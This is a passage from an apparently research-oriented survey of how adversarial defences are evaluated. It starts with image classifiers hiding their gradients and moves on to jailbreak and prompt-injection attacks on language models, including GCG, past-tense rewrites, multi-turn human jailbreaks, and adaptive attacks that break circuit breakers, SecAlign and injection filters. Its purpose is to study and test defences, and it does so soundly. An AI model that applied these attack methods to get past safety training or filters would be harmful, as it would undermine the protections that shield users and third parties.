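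Averaging gradients was not enough against another randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which drops some of a network's neurons at random on every pass. SAP's designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy, but they had attacked a faulty copy. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the copy left out a step in which SAP averages its outputs over many passes. Carlini had then set the copy to drop fewer neurons than SAP should, to keep it accurate on ordinary images. Against the correct version, the attack made the network give a chosen wrong label to fewer than half of the images, even with more than 10,000 steps.

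Inputs crafted on the undefended network worked against SAP 70% of the time, a sign that SAP was masking its gradient. Dhillon, who had co-designed SAP, and Carlini then applied BPDA. They kept the random dropping on the forward pass and left it out on the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 0.1%. The original verdict was therefore right despite the faulty experiment behind it. They discovered the error only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that careless use of BPDA often weakens an attack.

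### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences clean an image over many rounds, each working on the output of the last. The backward pass multiplies together one slope for every round, so the gradient can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, about $10^{-30}$ of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about $10^{17}$.

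A change of variables can avoid the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ that produces only images the cleaning step $g$ would leave alone, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$. Writing the image as $x=h(z)$ and searching over $z$ removes $g$ from the calculation:

$$\nabla_z f\big(g(h(z))\big) = \nabla_z f\big(h(z)\big)$$

The change of variables suits Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one made by a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. The generator can serve as $h$. Athalye and colleagues found generator-made images that looked like the originals and still fooled the classifier. These would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, but the real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and doesn't fully preserve even its own generator's images, so the attack failed. The researchers then used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images.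 BPDA also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence with a different generator, from a claimed 46% to 9%. The change of variables explains why Defense-GAN's principle is unsound, but it is the least proven of the three remedies because BPDA produced the measured results for both defences.

### The nine ICLR defences

These attacks were part of a larger case study, in which Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. They attacked each defence within the limits its designers had set. MNIST, in the table, is a standard set of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.031 is about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

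| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Limit on change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 root mean square | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 0% |
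| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per value | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 root mean square | 55% |
| Many-step adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per value | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The designers of four defences (thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) had also proposed combining them with adversarial training, but the table shows each defence on its own. Rows for different datasets are hard to compare because ImageNet is much harder to defend than CIFAR-10, and MNIST is much easier.

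Local intrinsic dimensionality, an unusual member of the group, is a measure for detecting adversarial examples by their distance from neighbouring inputs. Its designers said they didn't intend it as a defence. Defeating it required none of the three remedies. Adversarial examples that fooled the ordinary classifier with high confidence also escaped detection, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector.

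### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding shows how a hidden gradient can also spoil adversarial training. Goodfellow, one of its designers, had argued with other colleagues in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. Thermometer encoding was meant to break that linearity. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ digits, where the digit at position $k$ is

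$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A digit changes only when the pixel crosses a threshold, so the encoding has no useful gradient.

Ordinary gradient descent can't work on such inputs, so the designers built their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). On CIFAR-10, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. Accuracy rose to 80% when they used seven steps of LS-PGA as the inner maximisation of adversarial training. This looked like a large advance, because adversarial training without the encoding reaches about 47% at the same limit.

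The designers' own results contained a clue that something was wrong. Inputs crafted on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than LS-PGA caused with full access. The same reversal occurred in the ImageNet experiment.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a function that has a slope:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

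This function is zero up to the threshold and then rises steadily. Rounding its values up to the next whole number gives the original encoding. (The paper has them rounded down, which must be a slip, since that would turn nearly every digit into 0.)

With this substitute, the attack cut the accuracy of the network without adversarial training from 50% to 0%. With the limit halved, accuracy was still only 1%, so the encoding alone added no measurable robustness. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is 17 percentage points below that of a network adversarially trained without the encoding.

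When the designers tested their networks with LS-PGA, it overstated robustness by 50 points and made the worse of the two networks look better. They also used LS-PGA in training, but the inputs it supplied were too easy, and the network never learned to handle harder ones.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

After 2018, designers took adaptive attacks more seriously. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In 2020 they chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and found attacks that got around every one. Nearly all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, although the detailed accounts of three defences mention no such attempt. The successful attacks needed no new techniques. The designers had mostly gone wrong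 in choosing and tuning existing ones, as two of the cases show.

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values win, so the loss consists of flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the current stretch. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. They knew that gradient attacks might be misleading, so they also ran a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack.

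The designers mistakenly relied on attacks tuned to another network with the same architecture. Two such networks can differ greatly inside, so an input tuned to one may have little effect on the other. The designers had not tried attacks that query the defended network directly. Tramèr and colleagues did this, estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations to smooth out the jumps in the network's output. A hundred steps along these slopes reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it.

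ME-Net's designers evaluated it more carefully. ME-Net deletes a random selection of pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest, and passes the result to a classifier. The reconstruction shatters the gradient, and the random deletion makes it stochastic. The designers handled the shattered gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To handle the randomness, they restarted the attack several times from random points, but each step still followed the gradient for a single random deletion. They also devised two attacks for ME-Net, and both were less effective than the standard one.

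When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at every step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for the ordinary version and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net, like thermometer encoding, made adversarial training less effective, probably for the same reason. Some of the ordinary version's robustness was real, apparently because its classifier had been trained on damaged and repaired images. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked that classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, they could not get its accuracy below 10%.

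Hidden gradients were only one cause of failure in the study. One defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with each other, had been tested with attacks that stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and longer attacks combined with a second method brought it to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences, and had only partly broken two that their own attacks broke completely. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) offers a way to test their conclusion on newer systems by measuring whether language models can break published image defences on their own, a task its designers considered hard but not intractable for the models of the time.

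A later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, also hid its gradient. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Its gradients look meaningful to people, which seemed to rule out masking. AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their largest single gain came from crafting inputs on a version of the defence that simply averaged the layers' predictions, and averaging over the noise helped further. The 11% comes from a corrected attack, because an earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

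Some defences that clean their inputs have done better. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one compression-based model masked its gradient and failed against BPDA, but two others, which reconstruct more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. These two may still fail against a determined outside team, as other defences that passed their designers' own tests have.

### Why many-step adversarial training survived

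According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers have broken every defence that rests on experiments instead of proofs, except those based on adversarial training. In a talk on the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues said of the many-step version of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that they were "not able to break it at all", meaning they could not push its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. At 47% accuracy, the network still fails on more than half of the images.

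The network consists of ordinary layers, with no rounding, randomness or cleaning loop to obstruct a gradient, so the three remedies have nothing to undo. Training could still have masked the gradient, as training against one-step attacks does, but masking is much less effective against many-step PGD. PGD is also close to the attack that evaluators use, so they are less likely to find inputs that training missed. Mądry and colleagues had run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and found no sign of it.

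The 2020 study did not include standard many-step adversarial training among its thirteen targets, but it provides indirect evidence for the method. One target, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the predictions. Its designers built it on an adversarially trained network and reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the underlying network without Mixup, so almost all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. Mądry co-authored the 2020 study, but the 2018 evaluation, which he did not co-author, reached the same conclusion about his method.

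A defence's reported accuracy can also hold up because it is modest. Cascade adversarial training, the other 2018 defence without obfuscated gradients, trains mostly on one-step attacks and adds some many-step inputs crafted on an earlier network. Its accuracy is only about 15% at a perturbation limit where training on many-step attacks keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the 15% figure because the defence's designers had already tested it with a strong attack.

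The robustness of many-step training also depends on the set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues trained against small changes to any number of pixels. Athalye and colleagues point out that this gives only limited protection against attackers who limit a different measure of change, such as the total across all pixels. Such an attacker can change a few pixels by more than the training limit, producing inputs that the training objective doesn't cover.

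## Language-model tests too weak to find the failure

Evaluators who recovered a usable gradient for an image classifier usually had a strong attack. With a language model, even a correct gradient helps much less, because text can't change by small amounts. A test can therefore miss most of a language model's failures even when no defence is hiding them. Many tests also judge only one answer to each request, and some of those judgements are wrong.

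### Why searching over text is hard

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. The gradient shows how the loss would change if an embedding moved a little. An attacker who can only type text can't do that, and has to swap the whole token for another. For a swap from a token with embedding $e$ to one with embedding $e'$, the gradient gives the estimate

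$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

Like FGSM, this approximates the loss with a straight line, but two tokens can be so far apart that the approximation is inaccurate. Trying every string is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on text, uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on each one, keeps the best, and repeats. With default settings, this takes 256,000 model runs per request, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

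The attacker also lacks a clear objective. An attack on an image classifier can raise the loss on the correct label, but nobody has a formula for how harmful a text is. GCG and many similar attacks instead look for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement. A model may produce the phrase and then refuse, or comply without using it. When Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tested various models on a harmless request for a blog post, several safety-trained models gave such a phrase an extremely low probability even there, probably because their training data contained similar phrases. An attack that aims for the phrase will struggle against these models, even when they would give a harmful answer that starts differently.

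Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that such problems leave optimisation over text "close to random search", and that human experts often produce the best attacks.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed how little a failed attack can prove. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, they tried two leading attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. The better one succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the team built tests that were certain to have a solution. They put up to a million different token strings in front of a fixed piece of text, ran GPT-2, a small older model, on each combination, and picked a next token that appeared only about once in a million. The attacks then had to find any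 string that produced this token. Brute force solved every test by construction, but ARCA solved only 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

The same team attacked four models that also accept images, and succeeded every time by altering the pixels instead of the text. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too. GCG, a text attack, appeared the following month. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that GCG broke one refusal-trained Mistral model on 88.7% of requests.

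A small programming mistake can make even a good attack fail. Llama 2 starts each answer with a space token that doesn't show up in the printed text. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the GCG attack against it for 250 steps and succeeded on 91% of requests when their code allowed for this token, but on 63% when it didn't. The mistake produces no error message, so the model would look safer than it is to a tester who made it.

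### Two gradient attacks from 2026

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested whether the gradient helps. They used GCG to write prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent with tools such as email, then repeated the attack with randomly chosen tokens in place of the gradient's shortlist and everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Both versions still searched by running the model on their candidates and keeping the best. Surrounding the injection with random characters, without any search, did much worse.

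The comparison covered one model and two of the benchmark's four settings, so the random version's lead may be chance. But *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) also reports that a random search matched or beat gradient-based jailbreak attacks. In the ImageNet experiment, the better performance of a random first step over a gradient step was strong evidence that training had made the gradient unreliable. The same pattern is much weaker evidence of gradient masking in a language model, because nobody had given Qwen3-4B a defence that hides its gradient.

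The other result concerns diffusion language models. These start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, adapted GCG to two diffusion models and compared them with two ordinary models of similar size. The attack ran for 50 steps and added four or eight tokens to trivia questions to make the models answer wrongly. It cut one ordinary model's accuracy by up to 44 percentage points and the other's by up to 25. One diffusion model lost at most 5 points, and the other gained 2.

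The diffusion models' gradients had not vanished, and one model's were about five times as large as its ordinary counterpart's. But the loss swung up and down during the attack, while on the ordinary models it climbed steadily. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to randomness. The attack used one gradient per step, computed from a single random choice of which tokens in the answer were blank, and a different choice could produce a gradient pointing in a completely different direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) dealt with this problem in image classifiers by averaging many gradients at every step, and it might work here too.

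Yadav and colleagues claim only that the diffusion models resist short gradient-based suffixes like the ones they tested. They didn't try longer suffixes or more computing power, and they cite an attack built for diffusion models that succeeds almost every time. The diffusion models also had less accuracy to lose. Without any attack, these models answered only 18.5% and 22% of a larger sample of the same kind of question correctly, compared with 54.5% and 40% for the ordinary models.

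### How circuit breakers passed and then failed

Circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change a model's representations, the vectors its inner layers compute while processing text, without training the model on attacks. The designers reasoned that a model has to pass through certain representations to write a harmful answer, whatever attack prompted it, so disrupting those representations should stop even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

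Training uses a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, along with a frozen copy of the original model. Let $r_0(x)$ be the representation of a text $x$ in the original model and $r(x)$ its representation in the model being trained. For a harmful text $x_h$ and a harmless text $x_b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_h \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_0(x_h),\, r(x_h))\big) + c_b\,\lVert r_0(x_b) - r(x_b)\rVert_2$$

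The first term pushes the new representation of the harmful text away from the old one until the two are at right angles, where the cosine is zero. The second term keeps the representation of the harmless text where it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. If the model later starts to write something harmful, the redirected representations should turn the answer into a refusal or incoherent text.

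In the first tests, the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a Llama 3 model, with almost no loss of ordinary ability. One of the nine was an embedding-space attack, which changes the embeddings directly and doesn't have to correspond to any real text. Its gradient should be far more useful because it avoids the difficulty of swapping tokens, but this attack also mostly failed.

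This made Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspicious. In image classifiers, an attack that can change its input continuously and without limit should always succeed. They kept the original team's code and made three changes:

- **The optimiser.** The original attack was very sensitive to its step size. They switched to one that uses only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, and kept the original learning rate.
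- **The starting point.** The original attack started from the embeddings of a row of x's. The model would produce the target phrase and then carry on writing x's. They started from a readable instruction instead.
- **The number of answers.** They had the model write an answer after every five steps of the attack, 20 in all for each request, and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful.

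| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no circuit breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Original attack, circuit breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point, circuit breakers | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same with 20 answers per request, circuit breakers | 100% | 100% |

They did no further tuning. They also didn't test the optimiser and the starting point separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A small check by hand found that the judge raised one false alarm among 20 answers and missed three failures among another 20, which suggests that it wasn't inflating the result.

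The 100% success rate disproves the claim that circuit breakers are robust to this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The new attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so these results don't show whether the defence makes a model any harder to break. The attack is also an unrealistic threat to a closed model, because the attacker needs the model's weights. Zou and colleagues had called even their own version unrealistically strong. The threat is real for open models, though anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues later provided stronger evidence against the defence by breaking it with a reinforcement-learning attack that used only ordinary text.

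### How many tries a test needs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chatbots normally choose tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives the same answer every time. These tests may never show a harmful answer that random sampling would produce once in 50 tries.

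Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 100 harmful requests and sampled up to 50 answers to each resulting prompt. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that an automatic judge called harmful.

| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
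| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each request is tested with one answer, but less safe with 50. The attack's goal also affects the result. When the attack aimed to make the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible, instead of aiming for a set phrase of agreement, it succeeded against Gemma on only 6% of requests with one answer but on 79% with 50. Extra answers take little computing, since a single step of GCG uses about as much as generating 92 answers.

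How much can a tester conclude from a perfect score? Suppose each of $n$ independent tries has probability $p$ of drawing a forbidden answer. The chance of seeing none at all is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n=300$, the limit is 0.99%, so a model that never failed in 300 tries could still fail about once in a hundred tries. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a failure.

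Now suppose the true chance is 0.1% per try. A test of 300 tries would miss the problem completely 74% of the time. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The developer will probably see a perfect score, even though a patient attacker has a better than even chance of finding the failure. Both calculations also assume that the attacker's prompts are no better than the tester's.

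### When the tries are not independent

A test with 300 prompts may contain far fewer than 300 independent tries. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 30 requests, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the test has only 30 independent tries. The upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score then rises from about 1% to 9.5%. In the extreme case, sending the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding produces the same answer every time, which amounts to one try.

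Repeated random answers to a single prompt are independent, so the 63% holds for a request with a 0.1% chance each time. It may not hold when 0.1% is the average over many requests. Suppose a tenth of the requests have a 1% chance and the others have none. The average chance per try is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries on each request, the attacker will have succeeded on only about 10% of them, because nearly all the requests that can break will have broken and the rest never will.

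Real results show the same flattening. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 harmful requests without any attack, 46% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer within 50 tries, and 65% did within 1,000. If every request had been equally likely to draw a harmful answer, the chance would have been about 1.2% per try, and practically all of the requests would have drawn one within 1,000. A developer who extrapolated from 50 tries using a single average chance would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger from repetition alone.

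Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. A search such as GCG learns from every failed try, so later tries can have a better chance than earlier ones. But Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a provider may notice and block someone who sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. An attack that needs only a few well-chosen prompts is harder to detect, so a tester should report how many tries an attack used as well as how often it succeeded.

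### Mistakes by the judge

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers. If these mistakes are independent, then after 1,000 answers per request, the judge will have wrongly flagged at least one answer for 63% of the requests.

Early tests judged answers by refusal matching. A program searched each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counted the attack as a success if it found none. This method misjudges many answers. It counts off-topic, evasive or nonsensical answers as harmful because they contain none of the phrases, and it counts an answer as safe if it apologises before giving the forbidden instructions. Searching for forbidden words has similar problems. In a few cases, the word list that Carlini and colleagues used flagged answers in which Vicuna swore and then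 said it was only joking.

Circuit breakers produce incoherent answers on purpose, so a test that counts every answer without a refusal as harmful would make the defence look worse than it is. Judges based on language models have largely replaced refusal matching, but they don't remove the problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues cite evidence that one such judge wrongly labelled answers as harmful more often for models with circuit breakers than for other models.

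*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with people. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts match its description of the ratings.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

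These results probably understate how accurate judges are in everyday use. The sample leaves out nearly all plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and includes many answers from Best-of-N, an attack that produces many false alarms because it tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. The sample also leaves out every harmful answer that StrongREJECT missed, so the study provides little evidence about how often judges overlook real failures.

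Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate in one of the paper's comparisons, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This correction is rough because it doesn't account for the higher chance of at least one real failure when a judge flags several answers to the same request. It can also only lower a rate, since it doesn't add back failures the judge missed.

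The same problem affects the evidence for repeated sampling. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, with the same threshold and on two of the same models, so some of Gemma's rise from 20% to 87% may come from false alarms.

A judge can also make more errors on one model than on another. In a 2024 comparison that Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues re-examined, an automatic judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% of 313 requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 78.9%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. When people judged the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The automatic judge had raised false alarms on both models but more on Claude, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' invented example.

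Using several judges doesn't reliably correct their errors. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran two popular judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. At least one of the two judges must often be wrong. Judges can also agree with each other without being right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people.

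When testing agents, a tester can sometimes check what the agent did, such as whether it sent the email, instead of using a judge. Hofer and colleagues compared a language-model judge with such checks. The judge caught every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful on Qwen3-4B had worked. On GPT-5, where far fewer attacks succeeded, the figure was only 29.4%.

As real failures become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers a judge flags, so a repair can look less complete than it is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If retraining cuts the true failure rate from 40% to 1%, the measured rate will fall from 39% to 5.9%, and about 85% of the answers still flagged will be false alarms.

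Missed failures do the opposite, and they are harder to notice because testers rarely reread answers that a judge has passed. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that filters a model's answers with a program similar to the judge. This defence can score almost perfectly because the harmful answers that get past the filter also get past the judge. Retraining could have the same effect if a developer uses one judge both to choose the training examples and to measure the result. The failures that the judge misses would then appear in neither the training data nor the final score.

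## Training on a fixed collection of attacks

Many developers collect their attacks once and train on the same collection throughout. Training can't weaken these attacks, but the model can still reach a low loss without losing the flaw. With attacks $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and correct responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the developer minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

which puts no constraint on inputs outside the list. Suppose every attack in the list plants an instruction in the last sentence of an email. The model might learn to ignore instructions from strangers, or it might learn to ignore last sentences. Both rules give the same loss, but the second fails as soon as an attacker writes the instruction at the top.

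### A shortcut in the training data

Something similar happened with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. Its designers trained models on examples that had the planted instructions at the end of the untrusted text. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that a model trained this way ignored whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. They tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email to do tasks for a user. The model completed only 15.5% of the tasks, often because it returned nothing. When they moved about half of the planted instructions in the training examples to the beginning, it completed 84.5%.

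The attack success rate didn't reveal the shortcut. It was 1.9% without the shortcut and 0% with it, because a model that returns nothing doesn't obey planted instructions. The team found the shortcut only because they also measured how well the model did its ordinary work.

Random positions remove one shortcut, but the improved defence, Meta-SecAlign, still trains on very simple attacks. Most are an unrelated instruction from a standard training set, added before or after the text the user wants the model to work on. The rest add a fake exchange before the instruction. None includes an argument that the instruction is part of the model's job.

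### Other wordings

Refusal training can have similar gaps. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when asked directly, 57% after one rewrite, and 88% when the attacker could try 20 rewrites, although two other judges put the 88% figure at 65% and 73%. The rate for R2D2, a model trained against GCG, rose from 23% to 98%.

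The study also shows how a developer can block an old attack without making the model safer against a new one. GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, so a test using only those suffixes would have shown a near-total repair. Past-tense rewrites, scored by the same judge, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

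Adding the missing wording to the training data helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. The model had learned more than the individual prompts, since it also refused new requests in the past tense. But it refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. They didn't test whether the training also worked against other kinds of rewording.

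The newest models in that study, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview from 2024, answered 84% and 78% of the past-tense requests, though often with less detail. Static disguises hardly worked in the 2026 tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so developers seem to have defended against many of them since then.

### Longer conversations

A model can also learn to resist attacks only in the kind of conversation it saw in training. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three people could try each behaviour, with up to 30 minutes each. Against the three defences with public weights, which included circuit breakers, their success rate on 240 behaviours was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, all of which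 used a single message. Against the fourth defence, Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours, although its designers had reported 0% under automated attacks.

Of the successful human attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. Li and colleagues point out that developers often train refusals on short, single-turn conversations, which could explain this. But the study compared people who could use many turns with programs that sent single messages. Because no people were limited to one turn, the study can't show how much the extra turns contributed.

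*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using 2,002 pairs of tests on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. When the planted instruction called for immediate action, the attack never succeeded, whereas it succeeded 18.7% of the time against the undefended model. When the instruction was to wait for a later message from the user, the attack succeeded 11.8% of the time, always at that later turn. By then the instruction was part of the conversation's history and the newest message came from a trusted user, a situation Meta-SecAlign's single-turn training had not covered.

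### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against attacks adapted to each one. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt and adversarial fine-tuning, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. Fine-tuning had cut the success of ordinary attacks on a Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, but the agent had trained only on attacks that it already resisted, which is a rather weak form of adversarial fine-tuning. The study also used small models and gave the attacker full access to their weights.

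Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a broader test. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. For each of twelve defences, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Every attack repeats the same loop: it proposes some texts, scores how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and uses them to update the next proposals. The team carried out this loop in four ways:

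- **Gradients.** They ran GCG, but only against one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model had five tries per session and saw the target's response and a score after each. It went through 32 sessions per case, and training updated its weights towards what had worked.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of the best attempts and could query the target up to 800 times per case.
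- **People.** More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's actions and try again.

The automated attacks had ample computing power, and the reinforcement-learning attacker was also given the description of each defence from its designers' paper. The contestants didn't know that a defence might be in place. The search attack relied mainly on the target's visible responses, while the reinforcement-learning attack also used the probabilities the target assigned to the output the attacker wanted. Few outsiders can see these probabilities for a commercial model.

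| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
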